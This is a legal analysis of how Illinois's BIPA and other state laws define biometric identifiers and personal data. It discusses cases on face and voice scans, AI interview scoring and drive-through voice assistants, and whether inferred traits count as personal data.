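A rule that BIPA covers only scans that can identify a person would not settle who must be able to identify them. A company may be unable to identify a stranger from a precise scan of her face, while a face search service could use the same scan to find her name. *Zellmer* did not decide whether BIPA would cover that scan, because the judges had found that nobody could identify a person from a face signature.

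Several district judges have asked only whether the collector can identify the person scanned. In *Daichendt v. CVS Pharmacy*, customers sued over the scans CVS made when it took their passport photographs. The judge dismissed the first complaint because it did not allege that CVS had anything, such as a name or an email address, to link a scan to a person. The customers then added that they had typed their names, email addresses and phone numbers into a store terminal before the scan, and the judge let the case go ahead, although the scans were the same in both complaints.

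Ferrero reports that every lower court that had cited *Zellmer* when she wrote had asked whether the collector itself could identify the person, and some plaintiffs passed this test. In *Tibbs v. Arlo Technologies*, delivery drivers said that home security cameras had scanned their faces and hands, and the judge found that their complaint alleged enough about Arlo's capacity to identify them. In *Hartman v. Meta*, users sued over filters that overlay effects on a face. It was sufficient that they had given Meta usernames and passwords, and children's names for the version for kids. One of the district courts that ruled against plaintiffs, in a suit over Samsung's phones, did so because they had not alleged giving Samsung any such information.

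She proposes a two-step test instead. A court would first ask whether the data is on BIPA's list and can single out one individual, rather than a demographic group. If so, the court would ask whether any entity, not just the collector, could use it to identify the person. She argues from the text that BIPA restricts the collection of identifiers without specifying who must be able to identify the person. She also argues, on practical grounds, that companies increasingly scan people who have no account with them, or pass scans to other firms. Data brokers hold enough personal information to supply the missing name. If only the collector's ability counted, a company could scan the faces of millions of strangers and give the scans to a firm that could name them all, and the strangers would have no claim against the company that scanned them.

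The second step seldom changes the result, because if a scan can single out one individual, someone with the right database can presumably name that person. In practice, the test is whether the scan is detailed enough, and it doesn't matter whether the collector knows the name.

Ferrero applies the test to two suits. In *Pierce v. Photobucket*, users of a photo-sharing site and other people in their pictures alleged that the site sold their biometric data to AI developers. If the buyers can use the data for face recognition, as the plaintiffs say, it passes both steps and Photobucket is liable even if it cannot identify anybody itself. In *Perry v. Omnitracs*, truck drivers sued over cameras in their cabs that detected closed eyes, phone use and cigarettes. They dropped the case before a ruling, but Ferrero thinks it would have failed at the first step because the software appeared to detect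 behavior rather than recognize drivers.

The conclusion about *Perry* depends heavily on the cameras' purpose. But under *Hazlitt*, a scan's purpose is irrelevant if the scan could identify someone, and software that tracks a driver's eyelids must locate the eyes. In *Hartman*, Meta argued that its filters only estimated where the parts of a face were. The judge replied that such an estimate was "intrinsically unique" and might plausibly identify a person, though evidence could later prove Meta right. The drivers could have used the judge's reasoning in their own case.

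Businesses also object that the "any entity" standard would make an unlimited number of firms liable, down to the cloud provider that stores a customer's files. Ferrero answers that a company can avoid liability by getting consent or by using scans that cannot identify anyone, and that BIPA reserves its fixed damages for companies that were at least negligent. These answers are more useful to the cloud provider than to the company that collects the scans. A company that scans passersby may have no practical way to get their consent, and Ferrero accepts that it would have to limit the scanning.

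### The 2026 rulings

Natalie Delgado, an Illinois user of Facebook and Messenger, dictated messages, sent recordings and made audio calls. She sued Meta in 2023 for collecting her voiceprint. Meta wanted to limit the evidence to technology that it had "set up" to analyze the voices of Illinois users, but Judge Susan Illston of the Northern District of California refused in January 2025. In her order, *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, she treated whether data "is capable of being used to identify a person" as a fundamental issue for the parties to investigate.

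In June 2026 Illston denied Meta's request for judgment without a trial. Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio*, reports that she found a genuine factual dispute over whether Meta's voice-processing systems and account data could identify users by their voices. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's summary for employers describes the evidence as links between recordings and accounts, together with systems for probabilistic matching. Illston also rejected Meta's argument that a recording cannot become a voiceprint unless the speaker has formally enrolled by submitting a voice sample, but she declined to say exactly when a "mere voice recording" becomes a voiceprint.

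Meta then asked to appeal immediately, arguing that the ruling raised a pure question of law. According to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026), Illston refused in July because *Zellmer* had already set the legal standard. *Zellmer* rejected a nonuser's claim against Meta over photographs, but Meta has so far failed to defeat the voiceprint claim under the same standard.

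*Delgado* does not adopt Ferrero's second step, because the ability at issue is Meta's own. But it measures that ability by everything Meta has, including tools that Meta says it never applied to the recordings. So the same recording might be a voiceprint if a company with matching software and millions of accounts holds it, but an ordinary audio file if a small shop does.

*Hooks v. Northwestern University* reached the opposite result two months earlier. Northwestern used a platform called SpotMyPhotos to share photographs taken at its events. Judge Georgia Alexakis ruled on April 17 that a man suing on behalf of people attending the events had not adequately alleged that the platform collected any biometric identifier or biometric information, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026). The judge dismissed the complaint but let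 him rewrite it with more detail, according to Berg (2026), in *Northwestern Escapes Event-Photos Biometric Suit, For Now*.

### No final word from Illinois

The Illinois Supreme Court has not ruled on whether a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone, so federal judges can only predict how it would read the statute. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, left the question open in August 2026 in the Samsung case (listed on FindLaw as *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*). It assumed "without deciding" that face templates were covered and ruled for the company on another ground. A Seventh Circuit ruling on the question could also matter in California, because the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ordinarily defers on questions of state law to the federal appeals court whose region includes that state, as it acknowledged in *Zellmer*.

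The Illinois Appellate Court, which sits below the state's supreme court, ruled in at least two BIPA cases in 2026 without deciding whether a scan must be able to identify someone. According to Illinois State Bar Association summaries, the January decision in *Salinas v. Arthur Schuman Midwest, LLC* (2026) ended the suit because there was no evidence that the defendants had collected or obtained biometric data, and the April decision in *Thomas v. Cornerstone Services, Inc.* (2026) concerned the exemption for government contractors. The nearest thing to an official Illinois view is a 2017 opinion by the state's attorney general, which does not bind the courts. In a passage quoted by Morrison Foerster, the attorney general wrote that people commonly understand "biometric identifier" to mean a measurement "that identifies a person".

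Legislators could settle the dispute. *SB3122*, a bill that Senator Chris Balkema introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026, would exclude information that "cannot reasonably be used to identify an individual" from the definition. It would also exclude numeric strings that nobody could use to recreate the original identifier. The second exclusion could matter far more, because face recognition templates are numeric strings. A company might then hold a template that can identify a person, yet fall outside BIPA because the template cannot be turned back into a scan of her face. The published statute still has the old definition.

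### The store camera under each reading

The courts and commentators leave four possible readings, which give different answers for the store in Case A.

| What makes a face scan a biometric identifier | Does BIPA cover the store's scan? |
|---|---|
| It is a scan of face geometry | Yes |
| Somebody could use it to identify the shopper | Yes, if the measurements are detailed enough |
| The store itself could use it to identify the shopper | Probably not |
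| The store does use it to identify the shopper | No |

Under the broadest reading, found in *Konow*, *Brown* and *Colombo*, the store's scan counts as a biometric identifier because the software measures the geometry of a face. On that reading, the store has broken the law, because it has given no written notice and has no releases. The narrowest reading, which Apple argued for in *Hazlitt*, has little support left, even among judges who rule for companies.

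If it is enough that somebody could identify the shopper from the scan, the answer depends on how the store's program measures faces, which a shopper cannot see. One program might reduce a face to a few coarse proportions that thousands of people share. Another might compute several hundred numbers that differ reliably between faces, but use them only to estimate age, sex and mood. Experts could test which kind the store has by scanning a few thousand volunteers twice and checking how often a matching program pairs the two scans of the same person. If it usually succeeds, the scan can identify people, even if the store doesn't use it that way. Ferrero would probably put the camera in the first group, as she did the cameras in *Perry*, but without such a test that is a guess.

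The store has its best chance of winning if a court considers only the store's own ability to identify people, because it has no stored faces and does not learn who its visitors are. Small changes to the facts could alter the result, as they did in *Daichendt*. If shoppers checked in on a loyalty app at the door, the store could match the time of each scan with a name. If its security system included face recognition, a judge who followed *Delgado* might ask whether that system could identify people from the scans, even if the store had never connected the two.

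A Chicago shopper would most likely sue in an Illinois state court or the federal court in Chicago, and neither has to follow the Ninth Circuit. Judges in that federal court have ruled both ways, with *Martell* and the first *Daichendt* ruling favoring the store and *Konow* and *Brown* favoring the shopper. The store is more likely to win than to lose, because most judges now require some ability to identify the person, and many ask whether the collector itself has that ability. The store's position would be weaker if the shopper's lawyers could show early in the case that its software computes detailed measurements.

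Whatever "identifier" means, the store could also argue that it does not collect the scans, because it deletes each one within a second. The Ninth Circuit expressly declined to decide whether making and almost immediately deleting a face signature counts as collecting it. The Illinois Supreme Court has said that the verbs in the consent rule, including "collect" and "capture", all mean to gain control. A store that runs its own camera and software seems to control a scan while it exists, and the rule sets no minimum time.

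## Traits computed from a face or voice scan

The store in Case A deletes each face scan within a second but keeps a log of shoppers' estimated ages, sexes and moods. BIPA could cover the scan without covering the log. The estimates themselves almost never count as biometric information, though they may bother some shoppers more than the scan does.

### Why BIPA rarely covers the estimate

The store's estimate of a shopper as "about 34, female, annoyed" is not biometric information under BIPA, because the definition requires that the information be "used to identify an individual". The store uses the estimate to choose a picture for the screen by the door and doesn't try to work out who the shopper is. Similarly, an employer that attaches a personality score to a job application already has the applicant's name, so the score describes him without identifying him. The store's estimate does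 meet the rest of the definition if the scan counts as a biometric identifier, since the estimate is based on the scan and the definition applies however a company converts or stores the information.

The statute's wording is slightly ambiguous. "Used to identify" comes right after "biometric identifier", so it could describe either the information or the identifier. McDonald's (2023), in a brief defending its drive-through voice assistant, argued that it describes the information, so information based on an identifier counts only if someone uses that information to identify a person. On the other reading, a mood score would be biometric information whenever the company used the underlying scan for face recognition, even if nobody used the score to identify anyone. This would matter to a shop whose cameras both recognize returning customers and rate their moods. But the McDonald's reading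 better fits the category's purpose, which is to stop a company from converting a fingerprint into a code, identifying people by the code and claiming that it no longer holds a fingerprint. A mood score cannot replace a face scan as a way to identify people.

A trait estimate could still qualify as biometric information if it helped to identify someone. For example, a face recognition system might estimate a stranger's age and sex to rule out most of its stored faces before comparing the rest. Even then, the statute's exclusions might defeat a claim. The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* excludes from biometric information anything "derived from" the items that are not biometric identifiers, such as demographic data and photographs. Read literally, this exclusion does not cover an age computed from a face scan, which is demographic data but is not derived from demographic data.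 A court would probably apply the exclusion anyway.

Mood and personality are not demographic data or physical descriptions like height or eye color, but the exclusion for photographs may still apply to them. If software measures the face in a photograph and computes a mood from the measurements, the mood derives indirectly from the photograph. The store cannot use this argument to exclude the scan as well, because the "derived from" exclusion applies only to biometric information, not to biometric identifiers. The exclusions do not mention video or sound recordings, so a mood computed from a phone call would fall outside the definition of biometric information only if it is not used to identify someone.

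### Consent to a scan must state its purpose

A person who cannot sue over the estimate may still be able to sue over the scan, and failing to disclose the estimate can make the scan unlawful. If BIPA covers the scan, the written notice must state the scan's "specific purpose". Suppose the store asked shoppers to sign a release for face scans "to prevent theft" but also used the scans to rate their moods, a purpose the notice left out. BIPA defines a written release as *informed* written consent, so a shopper could argue that her signature was not a valid release, and she would not need to show that the law protects her mood.

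This route works only if the scan is a biometric identifier. The Illinois General Assembly also did not define "specific purpose", so a company may try a phrase such as "to improve your visit". That phrase is hard to call specific because it could describe almost anything. But "to estimate your age and mood and choose advertisements" would almost certainly be enough, and a company that states such a purpose can make any estimate it likes. An employer can also require employees to sign a release as a condition of their jobs.

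The company must give notice before it collects a scan. If an employer truthfully says in March that it scans faces for door access, and in June starts computing personality scores from the stored scans, each new scan after June would breach the rule unless the employer updated the notice. It is less clear whether the new use of the old scans is also a breach, because the March notice was accurate when the employer gave it. The company must destroy a scan once it has satisfied the initial purpose for collecting it, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first, so it cannot lawfully keep old scans indefinitely for possible new uses.

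The duties to destroy the scan, not to sell it, and not to disclose it without consent apply to the scan itself. A company could delete every scan on schedule, keep the personality scores computed from the scans for decades, and sell those scores without breaching any of these duties.

### Personality scores from job interviews

HireVue, a Utah company, sells software that employers use to record video interviews and optionally score candidates. Six people who had interviewed for jobs in Illinois sued it under BIPA in January 2022, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Deyerler v. HireVue Expands Biometric Privacy Law to AI Video Interview Platform*. They alleged that HireVue used "thousands of data points" from each interview to assess cognitive ability, personality, emotional intelligence and social aptitude. According to the original complaint in *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc*, facial expressions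 could make up 29 percent of a candidate's employability score.

Such a system would typically find points around the eyes, brows and mouth in each frame of video, record how they move, and weight each movement, much as the retailer's model in Case B weights each purchase. The applicants alleged that HireVue had collected the geometry of their faces without the notice and consent BIPA requires, had published no policy on how long it kept the data, had disclosed the data to storage vendors and had profited from it. They did not claim any right over the scores computed from that data.

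HireVue argued that its scans were not biometric identifiers. In February 2024, Judge Jeremy Daniel of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois briefly rejected this argument in *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc* (2024), because BIPA's list includes face geometry and the applicants had alleged that HireVue collected it "to identify and assess candidates". The ruling suggests that a scan can fall under BIPA when its main use is to judge someone's personality. But because the complaint alleged that the software also identified candidates, Daniel did not have to decide whether BIPA covers scans that only assess people. The title of Epstein Becker Green's article therefore goes somewhat further than the opinion.

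HireVue also argued that a newer, more specific Illinois statute, the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, displaced BIPA. That act regulates employers' use of AI to analyze applicants' videos. Daniel found nothing to suggest that legislators had meant to repeal or limit BIPA, and held that a company may have to comply with both. If HireVue had won this point, the newer law would have reduced Illinois applicants' rights against AI analysis.

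The applicants argued that HireVue violated BIPA's ban on profiting from biometric identifiers because employers paid for its software. Daniel rejected this claim because selling software is different from profiting from the applicants' data. He added that they had not explained how the profit harmed them individually. By this reasoning, the store in Case A would not violate the ban by using its scans to sell more clothes.

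Nobody established in court what the software measured. Richard Simmons, formerly HireVue's senior vice president of product, said in a declaration that the scoring tool was optional, that most customers did not use it and that it had assessed only one of the six applicants, Max Ellithorpe. Daniel considered the declaration when deciding that an Illinois court could hear the case, but he had to ignore it when deciding whether the complaint stated a valid claim, because at that stage a judge accepts the plaintiffs' allegations as true. He rejected another attempt to dismiss the case in late 2025. In January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026), the three applicants then suing dropped the case by agreement with the company.

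### Age and accent at the drive-through

Shannon Carpenter ordered food from an AI voice assistant at a McDonald's drive-through in Lombard, Illinois, and then sued the company for collecting his voiceprint. He alleged that the assistant used the pitch, volume and duration of customers' speech to infer their age, gender, accent, nationality and national origin. He also alleged that McDonald's combined voice recognition with license plate scans to recognize returning customers and suggest food based on their past visits.

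McDonald's asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the patent on the technology described a program that understands orders and does not identify speakers. The patent did mention identifying speakers' accents, gender and age, but McDonald's said this was part of a method for modifying artificial training data.

In January 2022, Judge Charles Norgle held in *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corporation* that age, gender, nationality, accent and pitch are not "individually" biometric identifiers or voiceprints. He reasoned that each can help confirm or rule out a person's identity, but none identifies a person by itself. The Ninth Circuit later reasoned the same way about age and gender in *Zellmer*. The word "individually" matters because a few hundred voice measurements could together distinguish one speaker from everyone else, even if each measurement fits thousands of people.

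Norgle nevertheless let the consent claim go ahead, because the assistant analyzed speech rather than only recording it, and Carpenter had alleged that McDonald's used it to recognize individual customers. In a footnote, Norgle added that collecting a voiceprint without consent breaches BIPA even if the company never uses it to identify the speaker. He dismissed a separate claim that McDonald's had disclosed the data, because Carpenter gave no facts to support it.

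By April 2023 the two sides had exchanged evidence, and McDonald's asked for judgment without a trial. In its brief, McDonald's described a system that first turns sound into numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which summarize how the energy in each short slice of speech is spread across frequencies. A statistical model turns these numbers into phonemes, the sounds that make up words, and the software matches those to menu items. Other software could use the same kind of numbers to recognize a speaker or estimate age.

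McDonald's denied that the assistant identified speakers or predicted their age or gender. Its brief states that identifying a speaker takes an engine designed for the purpose, a model of how the known person pronounces each phoneme and a long enough stretch of speech, and that both sides' experts agreed that the assistant did not have all three. Carpenter's expert concluded that it "did not perform speaker recognition". Carpenter also tried to connect orders with names through payment records, the mobile app and other databases, but McDonald's argued that no combination of them could identify anyone. No judge ruled on the company's account. Its lawyers report, in Jones Day's *McDonald's obtains dismissal after moving for summary judgment on BIPA claims* (2023), that the parties agreed to dismiss the suit shortly after the brief.

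McDonald's also argued in its brief that Carpenter had consented, because a sign in the drive-through warned of audio and video recording for "service improvement and quality assurance purposes" and because he kept coming back. If the assistant had made voiceprints, the sign would not have met BIPA's requirements, since it did not mention voiceprints and nobody signed a release. Customers also could not have learned from the sign about any estimate of their age or national origin.

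The company also argued that it did not "capture" anything, because the assistant kept none of the numbers it computed. It cited *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), in which an Illinois appeals court described capturing as recording in a permanent file. The store in Case A could cite *Barnett* too, but BIPA also covers a company that collects or "otherwise obtain[s]" a scan, and neither requires a permanent file.

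Lytx, whose truck cameras were at issue in *Lewis v. Maverick Transportation*, settled its biometric-privacy litigation for $4.25 million. The law firm Willkie (2025) describes the product as using machine vision and AI to predict distracted driving, which is classification. Bloomberg Law's *Lytx's $4.25 Million Biometric-Privacy Settlement Gets Final Nod* (2025) reports that half the money would go to Illinois residents and half to a larger group of drivers from other states, whose right to sue under an Illinois statute was in doubt. A settlement may reflect the cost of litigation as much as the strength of a claim, so this one does not show that BIPA covers distraction scores or the scans behind them.

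### Biometric definitions in other states

Outside Illinois, the result for a camera like the one in Case A depends mainly on whether the definition requires identification and whether it excludes data generated from photographs, video or audio.

Texas has the broadest definition of the four states compared here. The Texas Legislature's *Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier* defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or "record of hand or face geometry". The definition does not mention identification, though a store could use the argument from *Zellmer* that the word "identifier" implies it. The definition also does not exclude photographs. Under a 2025 addition, a company does not have a person's consent merely because an image "containing" her biometric identifiers is online, unless she posted it herself. This wording assumes that companies can take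 identifiers from images.

Texas legislators added that provision in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The act exempts the "training, processing, or storage" of biometric identifiers involved in developing, evaluating, disseminating or "otherwise offering" AI systems, unless someone uses the system to identify specific people. The act defines an AI system broadly enough to include the store's software.

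The exemption clearly protects the company that built the software, but a store in Dallas that measures shoppers' faces to guess their moods probably still needs their consent. The exemption does not mention capturing identifiers, which is the act that requires consent. It also does not mention deployment, although the next exemption, for fraud and security, covers "development or deployment". The store could argue that the exemption must cover systems in use, because otherwise it would not need an exception for identifying people. But the exception would still have an effect if the exemption protected only developers, because it would remove their protection when customers use the product for face recognition.

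The act also shows how Texas could have written a narrower rule. In one section that binds only government bodies, "biometric data" excludes data generated from photographs, video and audio. Another section bars government bodies from certain kinds of social scoring based on personal characteristics, "whether known, inferred, or predicted". The statute for companies contains neither the exclusion nor the quoted phrase. It requires a company to tell people that it is capturing a biometric identifier and get their consent, but not to state its purpose, such as estimating their mood. The indirect route is therefore weaker in Texas than in Illinois.

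Washington's law is much narrower. The Washington State Legislature's *Biometric Identifiers* (2017) covers data from automatic measurements of biological characteristics "used to identify a specific individual", and it excludes photographs, video and audio recordings and any data generated from them. The statute lists voiceprints as an example of covered data, but most voiceprints come from recordings and so are excluded. The definition might still cover a voiceprint computed from live, unrecorded sound, and the store in Case A could face a similar argument about live images. The store would still win because it does not identify anyone.

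The Washington store would also win for two other reasons. The consent rule applies only to a company that "enrolls" a biometric identifier, which means storing it in a database that matches it to a specific person. The company must also have a "commercial purpose", which means it wants to sell or disclose the identifier to someone else for marketing unrelated to the original transaction. Washington does have a useful rule that Illinois lacks: a company that enrolls an identifier needs new consent to use it in a way that is materially inconsistent with the terms on which the company got it. This would cover an employer that started computing personality scores from scans it had collected for door access, provided it had enrolled them for a commercial purpose as the law defines it.

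Washington residents also have the My Health My Data Act, which does not cover employees. Quarles' *Diving into the Washington My Health My Data Act* notes that the act's definition of biometric data is generally broader. Even so, BCLP's *Washington My Health Data Act FAQs* describes the act as covering records of how people type if they are "sufficient to identify" a consumer, so a mood label from a camera would not be biometric data on its own.

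The definition of biometric data in Virginia's *Consumer Data Protection Act* follows Washington's almost word for word. It covers only data used to identify a specific individual and excludes data generated from photographs and recordings. Neither the store's scans nor its mood estimates are therefore biometric data in Virginia. HireVue could make the same argument about its recorded interviews there.

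A 2024 amendment to the Colorado Privacy Act distinguishes biometric identifiers from biometric data. A biometric identifier is data from measuring a person's biological, physical or behavioral characteristics, such as facial geometry, that *can* be processed to identify that person uniquely. Biometric data consists of biometric identifiers that a company uses, or intends to use, for identification. Data generated from photographs or recordings does not count as biometric data unless a company uses it to identify people, but the definition of a biometric identifier has no such exclusion. Before collecting an identifier, a company must tell the person the specific purpose. The Colorado law therefore covers data that can identify someone even if the company doesn't use it that way, which settles the main question that Illinois courts are still arguing about.

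The Colorado store's legal position therefore depends on whether its software measures faces in enough detail to distinguish one shopper from another. If it does, the store has collected biometric identifiers without telling anyone why.

| State | Must the data identify someone? | Does the definition exclude data generated from photographs or recordings? | Does the law cover the scan in Case A? |
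|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Disputed for scans; information based on them must be used to identify | Only biometric information derived from photographs | Possibly, but the store is more likely to win |
| Texas | Not stated | No | Probably |
| Washington (2017 law) | Yes, through actual use | Yes | No |
| Virginia | Yes, through actual use | Yes | No |
| Colorado | Identifiers must be able to; biometric data must be used or intended to | Only from biometric data, and only if not used to identify | Yes, if the measurements are detailed enough |

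The last column concerns the scan. The log of ages, sexes and moods falls outside all five states' biometric definitions, because the store does not use it to identify anyone and the entries are too general to single anyone out. A chain with a store in each state could reduce its risk by getting signed consent on a screen by the door, with a notice that names the age, sex and mood estimates. It could then keep the log indefinitely under these biometric rules.

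## Personal data: whether a guess about a person counts

Biometric laws do not cover the store's log in Case A, the pregnancy score in Case B or the chatbot's note in Case C. Comprehensive privacy laws might cover all three, because they apply to almost any kind of personal data. But most of these laws define personal data without mentioning guesses, so a company can argue that its guesses about a person are not personal data.

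### Three ways to define personal data

State privacy laws usually define personal data as information that is "linked or reasonably linkable" to an identifiable person. A record with a woman's name is linked to her, and one without a name is reasonably linkable if someone could plausibly match it to her using other data. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, an industry-funded research group, traces the definition to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers "any information relating to" an identifiable person. Neither definition mentions how a company obtained the information.

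Oregon's definition of personal data, in the Oregon Revised Statutes' *ORS 646A.570*, includes "derived data" that is linked or could reasonably be linked to a consumer or to certain devices. The statute does not define derived data, but the ordinary meaning is data worked out from other data, which describes both the pregnancy score and the chatbot's note.

California's definition is the longest. It covers information that "identifies, relates to, describes" or could reasonably be associated or linked with a particular consumer or household. Its list of examples includes inferences that a business draws from anything on the list to build a profile of a consumer, covering matters such as preferences, behavior and intelligence. Blanke (2022) notes that this was the first American statute to name inferences in such a definition. The statute defines an inference as the "derivation of information,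 data, assumptions, or conclusions" from facts or any other source. Because this includes assumptions, a guess does not have to be well founded to qualify.

| | Most states | Oregon | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the definition mention inferences? | No | Yes, as "derived data" | Yes, if they serve to create a profile |
| Can data about a household count? | Not stated | Yes, through a device | Yes |
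| What does the definition exclude? | Public and de-identified information, and aggregate data in a few states | Public and de-identified information | Public, de-identified and aggregate information, and truthful information of public concern |

### The California attorney general's reading

Californians can ask a business for the "specific pieces" of personal information it has collected about them. California Attorney General Rob Bonta concluded in *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) that this right extends to inferences the business generated itself, unless an exception applies. He described an inference as a characteristic that a business deduces about a consumer from other information, and gave as examples "married," "homeowner," "online shopper" and "likely voter".

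Bonta set two conditions for an inference to count as personal data. The business must have drawn it from the kinds of information the statute lists, and must use it to create a profile, which he took to mean predicting "a salient consumer characteristic".

The condition about sources excludes very little, because the list includes names, purchase histories, online activity, location, job details and even "olfactory" information. It also includes inferences, so a business cannot avoid the law by basing one guess on another.

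The condition about profiles excludes some derived information. In Bonta's example, a business combines a customer's details with online postal data to find her nine-digit zip code, uses the code to complete a delivery and then deletes it. The business has derived new information about the customer but has not used it to predict anything about her. If it had used the code to guess her income and decide which products to show her, the guess would have become part of her profile.

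Kiley's letter had suggested that a business does not "collect" information it creates itself. Bonta replied that the statute gives people a right to information collected *about* them, which is broader than information collected *from* them. But he did not discuss the statute's definition of collecting as "buying, renting, gathering, obtaining, receiving, or accessing" personal information, which does not list creating it. A court could still find that a business that computes a score has obtained it. The definition of collecting also matters only for duties tied to collection, such as the right Kiley asked about, because information does not have to be collected to count as personal information.

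Bonta found further support in the law's history. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on roughly 87 million Facebook users, inferred their party and voting behavior, and used the results to target advertising in the 2016 presidential election. Legislators cited the scandal when they passed the CCPA. If the law did not cover inferences, it would still have applied to the Facebook data, but a user who asked to see her information would have received a list of her own activity without the political label the firm had attached to her.

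Opinions like this one do not bind courts or agencies, but courts give them considerable weight when no controlling authority exists, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2022). No court appears to have tested this one.

### Guesses drawn from public information

The most disputed part of the opinion concerns public records. Every comprehensive law excludes publicly available information from personal data, though the wording varies. In California the exclusion covers information lawfully made available from government records, information that a business reasonably believes the consumer or the mass media made public, and information disclosed by someone the consumer told without restricting the audience. Bonta accepted that a business need not hand over the public records themselves, but wrote that it must disclose anything it infers about a person from records such as tax rolls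 or vital records.

Davis Wright Tremaine objects that Bonta ignored a conflict in the statute. The firm argues that an inference keeps the character of the information it is drawn from, so if an inference from personal information is personal, an inference from public information should fall outside the law.

The statute's text supports Bonta's reading. The exclusion covers information that a government or a person has made available, and nobody has made the inference available. A county may publish house prices and marriage dates, but it does not publish the label "likely to divorce" that a company computes from them. The clause on inferences also refers to information "identified in this subdivision", not to *personal* information, and the list in that subdivision includes property records.

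The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted the same reading in *In the Matter of Background Alert, Inc* (2025). Background Alert ran a website that searched birth, marriage, arrest and other public records and sold reports on named people. The reports listed relatives, roommates and romantic partners who "may somehow be associated with" the person. California requires data brokers to register, and a company is a data broker only if it sells personal information. Selling public records alone would not have met that test. The agency found that the associations were inferences and that they "constitute Personal Information", so the company had broken the law by registering 250 days late.

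JD Supra's *More Scrutiny of California Data Brokers* notes that this was the agency's first settlement to deal with inferences. Background Alert admitted the findings and agreed to stop operating as a data broker for three years, and to pay $50,000 if it broke the agreement. Because the company settled, nobody argued against the agency's position. The facts also made the case easy, since the company advertised its ability to find "patterns" in public records.

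GPT-4 guessed the age, sex and income of Reddit users from their public comments in the study by Staab and colleagues. A company that did the same to Californians could probably treat the comments as publicly available, but under Bonta's reading it could not treat the guesses that way if it used them to build profiles. A 2024 bill would have gone further and removed information gathered by automated scraping from the exclusion for publicly available information, but its author dropped that part after industry groups objected that it violated the First Amendment. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025), another attempt to change the exemptions, stalled in committee in August 2026.

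### States that do not mention inferences

A company in Virginia or Texas could make a reasonable argument that its guesses are not personal data. California named inferences in its 2018 law, and most later legislatures did not follow its example. Oregon included "derived data" in its definition, and courts usually assume that added words have an effect. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership suggests that Oregon's term may expand companies' obligations when they make inferences, which implies that the obligations are narrower elsewhere. Most of these laws also regulate profiling, the automated processing of personal data to predict things about someone. A company could argue that legislators chose to regulate the process of making predictions, but not the predictions themselves.

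The arguments that a guess counts as personal data are stronger. A score stored under a customer's name is information linked to her, and the usual definition has no exception for information that a company computed. A wrong score counts too, because these laws generally let people correct inaccurate personal data, and that right would be useless if inaccurate data were not personal data.

California's text also helps companies less than they might hope. Its list of examples follows the words "includes, but is not limited to", and each example counts only if it identifies, describes or could reasonably be linked with a consumer or household. The legislators therefore treated an inference as one kind of linkable information, not an addition to it. Oregon's mention of "derived data" may likewise clarify the definition rather than expand it.

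The other states' laws do not mention inferences because they started from the Washington Privacy Act rather than California's law, not because legislators struck out a reference to them. Legislators can exclude inferences explicitly, as California did when it protected "neural data", meaning information from measuring a person's nervous system. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the definition had to exclude data inferred from nonneural information, because everything a person does ultimately arises from the nervous system.

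Colorado's regulations class some inferences as sensitive data, which is a subset of personal data, even though the Colorado statute uses the general wording. A court in another state would not have to follow Colorado, but it would probably also treat a guess as personal data if a company stores it about an identifiable person. The harder disputes are about guesses that nobody stores or that have no name attached.

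### Estimates that vanish within a second

Suppose the store in Case A moved to Los Angeles and stopped keeping its log. The software would estimate a shopper's mood, choose a picture for the screen and delete the estimate a second later.

These laws can cover an estimate even if it is deleted quickly. Oregon's definition of processing includes using and deleting data, and sets no minimum time. California lists "short-term, transient use" as a purpose for which a business may use personal information, such as to show nonpersonalized advertising during a customer's current visit. That provision would be pointless if short-lived information were never personal information.

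It is less clear whether the mood estimate would meet California's clause on inferences, which requires a profile. The provision on transient use applies only if the business does not build a profile, so its drafters evidently thought a business could use data briefly without building one. But Bonta excluded only inferences used for purposes other than "predicting, targeting, or affecting consumer behavior", and the store would use the estimate to target the shopper. His zip code example does not settle the question, because the business in it both deleted the code and made no prediction with it.

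The outcome would more likely depend on whether the store could tell who the shopper was. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define a kind of profiling that includes inferring emotion from someone's face or voice, but excludes processing of physical characteristics that "cannot reasonably be linked with" a particular consumer. That definition would cover a shopper who had just scanned her loyalty card at the door, but not an anonymous passerby.

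The store's log in the original Case A is more likely to count as personal data, because it records the time of each visit. If the log shows one woman of about 34 entering at 10:02, and the till shows a single loyalty card purchase at 10:09, an employee could match the two. At noon on a Saturday, with 60 people in the shop, the match would be a guess. So some entries in the log could be personal data while others are not. This doesn't help the Chicago shopper, because Illinois has no comprehensive privacy law.

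### Scores attached only to a device

Advertising companies often identify a phone or tablet by a number rather than by its owner's name. If a company attaches a pregnancy score to that number, California's law probably covers the score, because the law lists unique and online identifiers as personal information and protects consumers "however identified". Oregon's law covers data linked to a device that is linkable to "one or more consumers in a household".

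Elsewhere, a score on a personal phone is usually linkable to its owner. The common definition of de-identified data supports this, since it excludes data reasonably linkable to a device that is linked to an identifiable person. A score on a family tablet is harder to classify, because it may show that somebody in the house is probably pregnant without showing who, and the usual definition of personal data requires an identifiable person. The company could argue that the score is about the tablet. That argument is weak in a household with one adult woman and stronger in a house shared by five students.

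### Numbers that carry an unstated trait

Some systems do not explicitly record traits. They convert a customer's history into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and use it to find products that similar customers bought. No single number indicates pregnancy, but a simple model trained on the vectors of customers known to be pregnant might infer pregnancy from another customer's vector.

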